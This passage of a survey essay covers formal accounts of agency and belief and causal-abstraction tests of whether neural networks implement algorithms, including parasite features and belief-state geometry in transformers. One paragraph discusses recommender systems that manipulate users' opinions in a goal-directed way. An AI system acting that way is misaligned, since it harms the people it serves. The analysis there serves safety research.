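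But other interpretations fit the counter equally well. If the two hypotheses are that the coin lands heads 60% or 40% of the time, a reading of 2 stands for a credence of 0.69. The inputs needn't come from a coin at all. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor accept that the machine's dynamics can't determine which interpretation is correct, though they leave open that a designer's intention or natural selection might.

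Such maps are sometimes too easy to construct. Every machine has a trivial interpretation in which the hidden world has only one possible state and the machine is always certain of it. More interesting maps can be almost as easy to construct. The second hand of a clock is unaffected by its surroundings, but we can interpret it as certain that a lamp is on when the hand is at an even position and off when it is at an odd one, provided that the lamp in our model switches every second. The lamp doesn't have to exist, because a consistent belief can be false. For a machine like this, with no informative inputs, the consistency condition is little stricter than the standard by which a rock counts as computing.

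In other cases the maps are too hard to find. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor prove that a machine has only trivial interpretations, in which its beliefs never change, if it has finitely many states and every input could take it from any state to any other, however unlikely those transitions are. A counter that heat could reset to any reading once in a billion years would therefore have only beliefs that never change. They expect a similar condition to exist for machines that follow Bayes' theorem only approximately, and real hardware seems to need one.

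In their later theorem about regulators, Virgo and colleagues replace credences with sets of possibilities. The observer decides which combinations of system state and environment state count as success, then picks a set of successful combinations that the system and environment never leave once they are in it. In each state, the system "believes" that the environment is in one of the states paired with that system state in the set.

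We can apply this to a simplified thermostat. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heating is on and cools by one degree when it is off, and the thermostat switches on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. It then cycles through on at 19, on at 20, off at 21 and off at 20. It believes that the room is at 19 or 20 °C when it is on, and at 20 or 21 °C when it is off. This gives it two beliefs, compared with McCarthy's three and Dennett's half a dozen. But if we also accept starting at 18 °C with the heating on, its belief when on becomes "18, 19 or 20 °C", even though the thermostat is unchanged.

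The theorem covers every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has one state, so it has one belief, which never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in. They say that most interesting systems fall between the two, but they don't offer a way to measure where. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) connects maps of this kind with the older principle in control theory that a good controller contains a model of what it has to counteract.

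### Adding goals

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add a goal to the interpretation. They require the system's credences to follow Bayes' theorem and its actions to be the best for that goal given those credences. A system that meets both conditions is closer to what people mean by an agent, and the second condition rules out many maps that the first alone would allow.

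In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) ask which combinations of beliefs and goals fit a system's outward behaviour. They describe each combination as an imagined environment that sometimes sends a success signal that the system can't see. The combination fits if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

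McGregor and colleagues prove that for every system that doesn't act at random, there is a combination of goals and beliefs for which its behaviour is the only optimal one. In their construction, the system believes it is in an environment where any departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. This resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's mouse that wants to do exactly what it does, except that the beliefs are also made to order. McGregor and colleagues call the result a kind of no-go theorem for recognising agents by some special feature of their behaviour. They doubt that such made-to-order beliefs would ever help to explain a real agent, but they don't yet have a way to rank one combination above another. The mathematics is in a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

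The framework also shows that the beliefs and goals we attribute to a system depend on each other. Suppose a system's first move succeeds nine times in ten. If it succeeds, the system enters room X, and if it fails, the system enters room Y. The system can't tell the rooms apart. Pressing a red button succeeds in X, and pressing a blue one succeeds in Y. The system needs to succeed only once, so its second move matters only if the first failed, and it should press blue. An observer who saw only the second move might conclude that the system believed it was in Y. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always update the attributed beliefs in this way, as if the system had not yet succeeded. We can also attribute an accurate credence of 0.9 in X, but only if we change the attributed goal so that a second success is worth nothing.

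### Systems that would have acted differently

Kenton and colleagues object that Orseau and colleagues consider only what a system does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe does what an agent trying to block it would do. And if a system has only two possible behaviours, no description of its behaviour can be much shorter than the behaviour itself. Kenton and colleagues instead propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

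To test this, they draw a causal diagram with two kinds of variable. For the mouse on the ice, the ordinary variables are its choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on its causes. The mechanisms are the mouse's rule for choosing, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right. An experimenter changes one mechanism, gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change, and checks whether its rule for choosing changes too.

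A mouse that adapts will reverse its choice if the experimenter moves the cheese to the other side, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times in four. Two more experiments separate goals from means:

- The experimenter makes the cheese equally easy to get from either side. The mouse stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means to the cheese.
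- The experimenter makes the mouse's choice irrelevant to where it ends up. It stops responding to where the cheese is, so it had been adapting for the sake of what its choice would bring about.

Kenton and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, experiments like these identify every decision and every goal in a system. The agents must always choose the best action and know about every change, and the experimenter must be able to set every mechanism. Even then, the method counts two agents with the same goal as one.

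The requirement that the agent know about the change seems to reintroduce belief. Repeated trials avoid this problem for a mouse, but not for a system that has stopped learning. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that a program trained by reward and then frozen is not generally an agent, while the program together with its training process is. A frozen program could still pass the test for some changes. If someone tells a language model that a tool now works in reverse, and the model uses the tool accordingly, it has adapted without further training.

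The test can also correct a safety analysis. One proposal for stopping recommendation systems from manipulating their users was to reward the system for clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks. Its proponents argued that the system would have no incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues reply that this depends on how the model was made. If it was trained on records of how users had reacted to recommendations, a change in how people's opinions shift would change the predicted clicks, and so the recommendations. By their definition, such a system influences opinions in a goal-directed way.

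Our conclusions depend on which variables we include. In Kenton and colleagues' example, a designer draws a blueprint, a workshop builds a thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are either correct or not.

| Variables in the diagram | Decision | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correct readings |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correct readings |
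| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | The right kind of thermometer |

If we leave out the blueprint, the thermometer itself is what would have been different if people used another temperature scale, and if we leave out correctness, the thermometer looks like something the designer wanted for its own sake. All three descriptions seem reasonable, and they don't contradict one another about what would happen if someone changed the scale.

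### Two verdicts on the thermostat

Orseau and colleagues say informally that a thermostat is a borderline case between a device and an agent, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. A small calculation supports this. Suppose we see ten readings below 19 °C and ten above 21 °C, and the thermostat heats the room only when the reading is below 19 °C. For devices, D = 1/11 × 1/11 = 1/121. If the possible goals are a hot room, a cold room and a room near 20 °C, then A = 1/3 × 1/21 = 1/63, and the probability of an agent is 0.66. If we consider ten possible goals and only one fits, the probability drops to 0.37.

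Kenton and colleagues' conclusion doesn't depend on our list of goals. They conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone replaced the heater with a cooler.

Replacing the heater doesn't change the result of the first calculation, because we gave every error rate from 0 to 1 the same weight, including a rate of 1, where the agent always picks the worse of two actions. The rewired thermostat can therefore be modelled as an agent that wants the room near 20 °C but is always wrong, and this model fits as well as the agent model did before the rewiring. If we ruled out error rates above one half, the agent explanation would become extremely unlikely after the rewiring. The two methods would then agree about the rewired thermostat but could still disagree about the original one.

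That remaining disagreement is about which question to ask, not about how thermostats work. Orseau and colleagues ask whether attributing a goal to the thermostat helps to predict what it does in ordinary use, and it helps a little. The thermostat wouldn't find another way to reach the goal if its usual way stopped working, which is what Kenton and colleagues ask about. Someone who wants to know how hard it would be to stop a system from reaching its goal needs to answer the second question.

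### Is agency relative in the way velocity is?

Abel and colleagues extend the point about variables to everything that makes a system an agent. They argue that any verdict depends on a frame of reference, made up of four choices:

1. Where the system ends. Niels Bohr's example was a person with a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. With a neural network, we might include every layer or only the last few.
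2. Which causal variables decide whether the system is the source of its actions. A bird flaps its own wings, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it has probably not done anything.
3. What makes a goal meaningful. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
4. What counts as adapting. A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if only a change in the rule does.

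They present this as a philosophical argument and leave a mathematical definition of frames, and a proof, to later work.

Relativity of this kind can be harmless. A passenger walking forward through a train at 1 metre per second may be moving at 31 metres per second relative to the platform. Neither speed is the true one, but a simple rule converts one into the other, and both observers agree about when the passenger will reach the next carriage. Putnam's freedom to group the states of a rock is different, because two people who group them differently have no rule for converting one computation into the other, and neither can predict anything new about the rock.

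Choosing a boundary and variables looks more like choosing a reference frame for velocity, where we can convert a measurement in one frame into a measurement in another. If we know how the workshop turns blueprints into thermometers, we can work out the diagram that leaves out the blueprint from the one that includes it. Two people who disagree about whether the stick is part of the person can still agree about what the person will find by tapping the ground. The choice of what counts as adapting also seems harmless, as long as people say which changes they mean. But Abel and colleagues don't give a general rule for converting verdicts from one frame to another, so the comparison with velocity is still only an analogy.

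The choice of goals is closer to the case of the rock, because McGregor and colleagues prove that every predictable system is a perfect agent if we may choose any goal and any beliefs after seeing what it does. The usual remedy is to require that the goal be simple, as Kosoy's definition of an agent does, or that it help us predict something we haven't yet seen. Abel and colleagues mention that predictive power could be a principle for selecting frames. If so, calling the choice "arbitrary" is too strong, since Abel and colleagues show that different frames can give different verdicts, but not that the frames are equally good. We learn nothing by attributing to a rock the goal of seeming like a rock, but if we attribute to the mouse the goal of getting cheese, we can predict where it will go in a new maze.

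More recently, *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) defines an agent only relative to a frame, a list of choices that includes what counts as outside the system, which large-scale features count as objects, how far ahead to look and what upkeep the objects receive. Its claims compare systems under the same choices. This seems sensible, since two passengers can find out who is walking faster without settling whose frame is right. Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, instead measures how far a system is from an ideal agent that balances curiosity against control, but concedes that this definition of an agent has rather weak formal grounds.

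Levine points out that people can measure something about agency while they wait for a definition. One such measure is an AI system's time horizon, which is the difficulty of the hardest tasks at which it still succeeds about half the time. Anyone who uses the same tasks and difficulty scale should get roughly the same figure. But we can't tell from it what the system believes or wants, because a drone with a faulty map and a drone with a harmful goal could fail the same number of deliveries.

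## Causal tests of whether a neural network runs a given algorithm

To find out whether a drone has a faulty map or a harmful goal, we would have to look inside it, which we can do if it runs on an artificial neural network. Such a network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each unit calculates a number, its activation, from the activations in the previous layer, using weights learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every activation, overwrite any of them partway through a run, and repeat the run as often as they like. Nobody can do that with a brain, which is why Geiger and colleagues use networks to test ideas about implementation.

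Full access to a system doesn't guarantee that we'll understand it. In 2017, Jonas and Kording applied the standard tools of neuroscience to a microprocessor. They could observe every part of it, but they couldn't give a meaningful account of how it was organised, even though engineers had designed it in neat modules (described in Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026, *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*). We also need a hypothesis about which algorithm the system runs, and a test that the hypothesis could fail.

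### Swapping one step between two runs

Psychologists have used the following task to study abstract thought in children and animals. The participant sees four objects and has to judge whether the first two are the same, whether the last two are the same, and whether those two answers match. The final answer is yes for A A B B, because both pairs are the same, and for A B C D, because both pairs differ. It is no for A A B C, because only the first pair is the same. People and chimpanzees can do this, but pigeons have shown no success.

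The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. L records whether the first two objects are the same, R records whether the last two are, and the output is yes if L and R match. A network that always gives the right answer might use this algorithm, or it might never check each pair separately.

An interchange intervention tests whether a neural network runs a given algorithm. We choose two inputs, a base and a source, and ask what the algorithm would output for the base if one of its intermediate variables, L, had the value it has for the source.

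| Run | L | R | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: A A B C | same | different | no |
| Source: D E F F | different | same | no |
| Base, with L taken from the source | different | different | yes |

We then do the same to the network. We run it on the source and record the activations that supposedly hold L. We then run it on the base, replace those activations with the recorded ones, and let the run continue. If the network now outputs yes, it matches the algorithm's prediction, and it can't be repeating its output from either original run, since both were no. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted output. In a yes-or-no task like this one, guessing would score about 50%.

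Causal abstraction is the general relation that these swaps test. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let ω translate interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(the network's run under i) = the algorithm's run under ω(i).

So we get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate, or translate first and then intervene on the algorithm. This lets us test Chalmers's counterfactual condition experimentally. He asked what a system would do from combinations of states that never occur, and we can put the network into those combinations and observe what it does.

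Geiger and colleagues describe a small, hand-built network in which L is easy to find. The objects are numbers. One unit holds the amount by which the first number exceeds the second, another holds the amount by which the second exceeds the first, and each holds 0 if there is no excess. Both units hold 0 exactly when the objects are the same, so we can swap L by swapping the values of those two units.

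Trained networks seldom keep each variable in its own set of units. In a network that had learned the four-object task, Geiger and other researchers could not find L or R in any set of units, but found them after rotating a layer's activations. Suppose that L depends on the sum of two activations, while their difference carries some other information. Overwriting either unit would change both L and that information. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives two new quantities, one proportional to the sum and the other to the difference. We can then replace the first without changing the second, and rotate the axes back.

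Researchers call the translation from activations to the algorithm's variables an alignment map, a term unrelated to aligning AI with human aims. They usually train the map so that as many swaps as possible produce the output the algorithm would give. Alignment maps relax Chalmers's rule that each part of an automaton needs its own physical region. He left open how far the rule could be relaxed before it allowed false implementations again.

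### A theorem about unrestricted maps

For neural networks, there is now an answer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if an alignment map can be any reversible function, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task perfectly. They make five assumptions:

1. We could number all the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as we can with texts and digital images.
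2. Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
3. In every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

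They also prove that transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, almost certainly satisfy the assumption about lost information before training if activations have unlimited precision. The fourth assumption excludes only networks that are too small for the algorithm. The theorem covers interchange interventions, in which every swapped value comes from a run on some input, a run that may itself include other swaps.

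The proof constructs the map. It first assigns a code to each state that a layer can reach, chosen so that any single entry identifies the state. Suppose A A B C gets the code (17, 17) and D E F F gets (42, 42), and we let the first entry stand for L. This works because 17 identifies the input, which determines whether the first two objects match. If we now take L from D E F F and put it into the run on A A B C, we get (42, 17), which is not the code of any input. The algorithm's output in this case is yes. By the third assumption, some sets of activations make the network output yes, and there are infinitely many of them, since a small enough change to the activations doesn't alter the output. We pick one of these sets that has no code yet and define the map to translate (42, 17) into it.

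We do the same for every other combination. We never run out of unused activations, because the combinations are countable and a continuous quantity has uncountably many possible values.

The network does not compare any objects after such a swap. Whoever writes the map works out L, R and the answer in advance, and the rest of the network only turns the chosen activations into a "yes". Geiger and colleagues recognised this as a stronger version of the old triviality arguments. Putnam also worked out what each state of the rock would lead to before he chose its label. The theorem is even closer to his other claim, that any system with the right input-output behaviour runs every automaton with that behaviour. When Chalmers extended that claim to automata with separate parts, each part had to keep a record that soon became larger than the universe. Nothing has to grow in the theorem, because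 a single activation with unlimited decimal places can hold a record of any length.

Real computers store activations with limited precision, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to any physical machine. It also doesn't show that anyone could find the map. Both limitations are reasons to test what happens in practice.

### Matching networks that cannot do the task

Sutter and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 16 units on the four-object task until it was more than 99% accurate. They then tried increasingly powerful maps. The simplest used the units as they were. Linear maps could rotate or reflect a layer's activations. Non-linear maps, which were reversible neural networks, could also bend and stretch them.

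With non-linear maps, the algorithm that uses L and R matched every layer almost perfectly. With linear maps, it matched the third layer much less well than the earlier ones. The evidence that the network compares the pairs early on and keeps only the result therefore depends on the choice of map.

The most complex maps scored over 80% even on networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. As training went on, simpler and simpler maps reached high scores.

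The maps failed for one algorithm, which copies the first object unchanged and leaves all the comparing to the final step. In the trained network, every kind of map scored about 50%, no better than guessing, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists if its assumptions hold. When Sutter and colleagues fitted a non-linear map to only 1,000 swaps, it got over 99% of those swaps right, but when they fitted it to 1,280,000, it got no more than 55% right. The network still contained the information, since no two of 1,280,000 random inputs gave the same activations, but some activations were very close together. In the third layer, the closest activations for inputs that agreed on both L and R were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed on at least one of them, so a map has to separate nearly identical states to recover the first object.

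Geiger and colleagues emphasise how hard it was to find the maps that the theorem guarantees. They were hard to find for this algorithm, but much less so for the others. The failure does show that a map of limited size can't match the network to just any algorithm, and that we can learn something about the network from the algorithms that can't be matched.

The next experiments used Pythia, a family of language models that comes in several sizes, with copies saved throughout training. The task is to complete a short story. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm being tested checks whether the giver is the first or the second person named at the start, then outputs the other name. Of the four sizes tested, only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task.

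With non-linear maps, models of all four sizes matched the algorithm perfectly when their weights were random. The fully trained models with 31 million and 70 million weights, which still couldn't do the task, matched it less accurately. Sutter and colleagues suggest that long training concentrates the activations of small models in a few directions, which makes information harder to extract.

The theorem doesn't cover models that fail the task, because they break its fifth assumption. The likely explanation is that the maps learned the task themselves, since they trained on a million swaps, some had eight layers of their own, and a random network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it. By Aaronson's standard of how much work a system saves us, such a network is close to the rock, because the map does nearly all the work of picking the right name.

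In the 410-million-weight model, the eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later. Linear maps came close only at the end, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify inferring from this that training made the model store the order of the names in a simple form, though they find the inference tempting. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may have learned part of the task.

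This leaves researchers with what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If we allow only linear maps, we may miss information that a network stores in another way. For example, some small networks trained to repeat a sequence use the direction of an activation pattern to represent a symbol's identity and the pattern's size to represent the symbol's position. But if we allow any map, every algorithm matches. We could allow maps of moderate complexity, but nobody has a principled way to set the limit. Researchers had already disagreed about this for probes, the small models they train to read information from activations, and they never settled the dispute.

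### Accepting the loose definition

Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements an algorithm if any reversible map, however complicated, makes the two match. They argue that such a map gives us perfect control. For every question of the form "what would happen if L were different?", we can use the map to find which activations to change, and the network then behaves as the algorithm would. If explaining something means knowing what would change it, they consider this a complete explanation of a single network with a fixed set of inputs.

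They add that a claim about implementation can be true without being a good explanation. One of their examples is a circuit for the four-object task that stores L and the final answer but never stores R. Since the answer is yes exactly when L and R agree, a suitable map can recover R from the two stored values. Under the loose definition, the circuit therefore runs the algorithm that compares both pairs. But it would be odd to explain its success by saying that it checks whether the last two objects are the same.

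This seems odd to Geiger and colleagues because we rarely want to explain one fixed list of behaviours. We have seen only a sample of what the system does, we want to know how it will change with further training, and the task is usually not precisely defined. They imagine a child who can do the task with shapes and smiling or frowning faces, and who can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one. If the child really compares each pair and then compares the results, we would expect them to do the task with shapes and arrows too, since only the inputs to R have changed. If they can't, we picked the wrong algorithm, or one that holds only for faces.

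Applying this to networks gives a test that the theorem's made-to-order maps should fail. Sutter and colleagues ran a version of it. In their main experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. They then trained maps for the 410-million-weight model on one set of names and tested them on another.

| Model and map | Names seen in training | New names |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights, non-linear map | Nearly perfect | Fails |
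| Fully trained, non-linear map | Nearly perfect | Perfect |
| Fully trained, linear map | Nearly perfect | Fairly high |

Testing on new names distinguished the model that can do the task from the one that can't, even though both had matched the algorithm before. This is good evidence for the reply, at least for one model and one task. It also suggests that the map's complexity was not the real problem, since the non-linear map worked well on new names when the model contained the relevant structure.

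It is less clear whether the reply solves Putnam's problem. It no longer uses the word "implements" to distinguish the circuit that compares both pairs from the one that doesn't, so the question of which algorithm a circuit runs becomes a question of which algorithm best explains it. This can't satisfy someone who thinks that having a mind is a matter of running the right algorithm. On the loose definition, a network that solves a task runs every algorithm for it, including any that would supposedly give it a mind. To avoid this, they would have to say that having a mind depends on which algorithm best explains the network, and Geiger and colleagues tie good explanation to what people want to know.

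For someone who wants to predict an AI system, the new question is better than the old one because people who agree on which new names to test will agree on whether the map works. They may still disagree about which new cases matter, since a map could work for new names but fail for sentences in another language or stories with a third character. This choice is like the choice of which changes count as adaptation, and it does no harm if people say which cases they mean.

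Correct answers on new inputs can't show which correct algorithm a network runs, because all correct algorithms for the four-object task give the same answers. To choose between them, we need cases in which they differ, such as swaps on new inputs, as in the experiment with names, or inputs the network gets wrong. A network that misjudges whether two faces match should make mistakes wherever its answer depends on that judgement.

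Further training may be the most informative test. The program that stores the number 0.75 and the one with a long table now make the same choices. If we trained both to choose differently in a single case, we would expect the first program's other choices to shift too, but not the second's. Sutter and colleagues' experiments did not test predictions of this kind.

The reply also affects how a network can be wrong about something. Suppose a network matches the algorithm except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. We want to say that it misrepresents that pair, but another algorithm with this exception built in matches the network exactly, and relative to that algorithm the network makes no error. Geiger and colleagues answer that we may prefer the simpler algorithm despite its worse fit, because it is likely to predict more. They also suggest that the network's errors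 may be the ones that further training tends to correct. That would supply a standard for error other than the network's present behaviour, without having to rely on a designer's intentions.

### Linear maps can also mislead

Until recently, linear maps seemed to be the safe option in this dilemma, because nobody had a similar theorem for them. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) then showed that linear maps can also find algorithms that a network doesn't use.

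One example starts with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that "the key" leads to "is" and "the keys" to "are". Adding a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman, without connecting its output to anything, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Yet a linear map can then make it look as if the subject's gender controls whether the verb is singular or plural.

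For example, suppose that the extra unit holds −1 for a man and +1 for a woman, and that a second quantity in the same layer makes the verb singular when it is negative and plural when it is positive. This second quantity is −0.5 for both "the man" and "the woman". A map that rotates by 45 degrees in effect replaces the two numbers with their sum and their difference.

| | Gender unit | Verb quantity | Sum | Verb quantity minus gender unit |
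|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man (base) | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| The woman (source) | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Base, with the sum taken from the source | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Swapping the sum makes the verb quantity positive, so the model continues "the man" with "are". The map has transferred information from a unit that affects nothing to a quantity that affects the choice of verb. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

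Their theorem requires two directions in a layer, one that separates the inputs into two groups and one that pushes the output one way or the other. If the groups are far enough apart relative to the spread within each, some reversible linear map makes the network match an algorithm in which the grouping controls the output, even if the two directions are unrelated. Under stricter conditions, they prove the same for rotations.

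They used a rotation followed by a small linear map on just two dimensions, and found the link between gender and verb number in Pythia, a real model with a billion weights and no added unit. Their other case is more worrying because it tests an algorithm that researchers had seriously proposed, which nobody would have done with the first. To add 27 and 64, people add 7 and 4, write 1 and carry 1 to the tens. A benchmark for methods of interpreting networks suggested that language models might have a variable for whether to carry. If so, replacing that variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

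Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1, a model with eight billion weights that adds two-digit numbers almost perfectly. The slightly more flexible map produced the predicted answers on problems it had not seen in training. But when Sutter, Yao and colleagues varied the activations within the two dimensions the map used, sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, while the answer changed along the other. When they deleted both dimensions, accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. This is strong evidence that the model adds without using the map's two dimensions, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a removed part.

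The same method could use the presence of a carry to shift answers by amounts other than ten. The comparison case was real subject-verb agreement, where singular subjects already lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and plural subjects in the region where it produces plural verbs. We would expect this if the model uses the same information that was found with the map.

In 2024, Makelov and others described swaps that work by linking a direction with no effect on the output to one that is normally inactive, and called them illusions. Wu and others replied that a map is not wrong merely because it uses such directions. The new result doesn't depend on who was right in this earlier dispute, since both directions may be in ordinary use, for unrelated purposes.

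Parasite features make the reply about generalisation harder to apply. The map for carrying worked on new sums, so success on new inputs of the same type is not enough. We also have to check that the pathway is active without intervention. A deletion helps to show what the network relies on, whereas a swap shows what it can be made to do. This requirement resembles the reply to Maudlin's Olympia that the input must be an active cause of what the machine does.

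### Several matches and incomplete scores

Even without parasite features, a match between an algorithm and a network need not be unique. Sutter and colleagues noted in 2025 that, according to Méloux and others, several algorithms can match one network, and one algorithm can match several parts of it.

Some of these results are harmless. An algorithm that stores only L and does everything else in one step is a less detailed version of the one that stores L and R, so a network can run both, just as one program can be described in more or less detail. The difficult cases are rival algorithms that imply different behaviour after a change to the network, and for those we need a score that goes down when an explanation is wrong.

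Méloux and colleagues tested more than thirty such scores on ten simulated systems. Some of the systems were static and others changed over time, with either continuous or discrete states. Each had an agreed correct explanation, and the researchers wrote the map by hand. They then damaged either the system or the explanation so that the two no longer matched, and checked whether each score reflected the mismatch.

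Only scores based on interventions reliably showed whether a system ran a given algorithm, and only if they also tested the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out. Scores based on outputs, on how outputs respond to inputs, or on what information the internal states carry were not reliable. An explanation usually covers a few variables, on the assumption that the rest don't matter. To test that assumption, we have to change the rest and see whether the result changes. Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't require this. It also compares only the final outputs, so a score can be perfect even if the intermediate steps don't match those of the algorithm.

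Méloux and colleagues propose a measure called the causal abstraction error. They intervene on the system, translate the resulting state and measure how far it is from the state the explanation predicts, over many sampled inputs and interventions. The interventions include changes to parts the explanation ignores. The measure detected every damaged explanation in all ten systems, and could stabilise after as few as 30 interventions.

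This kind of check might have exposed the false carrying variable, because whatever Llama uses to carry lies outside the two dimensions the map picked out. But the researchers already knew the right map for the simulated systems. In a trained network, a search procedure has to find the map, and if it tries enough maps against any fixed score, it may find one that passes for the wrong reasons.

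## Looking for beliefs inside trained networks

Méloux and colleagues knew the right answer for their simulated systems. Researchers can study belief under the same condition by training a network on data from a process they designed. They can then calculate what an ideal observer of the process would believe at every step and compare this with the network's activations.

### An ideal observer's credences

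*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses hidden Markov models, which move at random between a few states and emit a symbol at each move. An observer sees the symbols but not the states. One example emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random, and repeats. Its hidden state is its place in this cycle.

Let η be the list of the observer's credences in the states, and let T(x) be a table of the probabilities of emitting symbol x while moving from each state to each other state. When the observer sees x, Bayes' theorem gives the new credences

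η′ = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

An observer who starts watching at an unknown moment has a credence of 1/3 in each state. If the first symbol is 1, it can't have been the fixed 0, and it is twice as likely to have been the fixed 1 as the random digit. The observer's credence that the random digit comes next is therefore 2/3.

| Symbols so far | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random digit is next | Probability that the next symbol is 0 |
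|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two rows give the same prediction for the next symbol but different credences, which matter one step later. If the next symbol is 0, the observer who has seen 1, 0, 0 knows that a 1 follows, while the one who has seen 0, 1, 0 knows that a 0 follows. A network might therefore represent such cases differently even if it only has to predict the next symbol. It might instead recompute everything from the whole sequence at each step, so Shai and colleagues tested whether networks represent the difference.

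With three hidden states, we can draw each set of credences as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the state. For the process in the main experiment, the points an ideal observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern with fine detail at every scale. Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on the symbols alone and recorded the 64 activations in its final layer for every input. They then used linear regression to find the two-dimensional slice of these activations that best matched the ideal credences, and found the fractal in that slice.

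With a flexible enough map, one can find almost anything in a network, so the controls matter as much as the picture. The fractal appeared only gradually during training, so the network's design didn't produce it. A regression fitted to 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled which credences went with which input, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle.

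The network might still store only its predictions for the next symbol, and the regression might recover the credences from those. The first process can't rule this out, because its predictions and credences carry the same information. A second process allows a test, because many of its 36 possible sets of credences give the same prediction. The distances between the network's representations closely followed the distances between the ideal credences (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but not those between the predictions (R² = 0.31). This geometry appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all the layers. A network doesn't need a linear layout to predict well, since someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts this process perfectly without one.

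These results partly answer a worry about Virgo, Biehl and McGregor's counter, which is that we could interpret its readings as credences about many different hidden worlds. Shai and colleagues use the smallest of the infinitely many hidden machines that can produce the same symbols, so two people who follow that rule will look for the same credences.

### From toy processes to language models

The 2024 experiments established that the network contained the credences, but not how it updated them. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) found that attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the input, carry out a restricted form of Bayesian updating. The theory could predict the resulting patterns of attention.

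Real text depends on many hidden facts at once, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of facts. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained networks on five hidden processes running side by side. Tracking credences over every combination takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes ten. The networks ended up using about ten. Early in training they represented the processes separately even when the processes were related, which made their predictions worse. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the mathematics to agents that exchange information, with each agent's credences forming one component of the credences of the whole.

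Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, used text closer to ordinary language. A language model wrote the text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. About every 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), the direction changed to one of its two neighbours. A small network trained on this text matched the ideal observer's credences with an R² of 0.49 and identified the current direction 58% of the time, against 76% for the ideal observer. But a control network, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same text. Most of the match therefore came from recognising the direction from the words, and the small remainder from learning how the direction changes.

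Reading credences out of a network does not show that the network uses them. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, tested whether six openly available language models do so, without training them further. They gave the models prompts of 20,000 letters generated by 40 different hidden Markov models. Linear probes recovered the ideal credences, with peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. The researchers then replaced the activations at the last ten positions with activations that corresponded to other credences. In the last third of the layers, this shifted the models' predictions to those the injected credences implied. Injecting random credences did not move the predictions to the same target.

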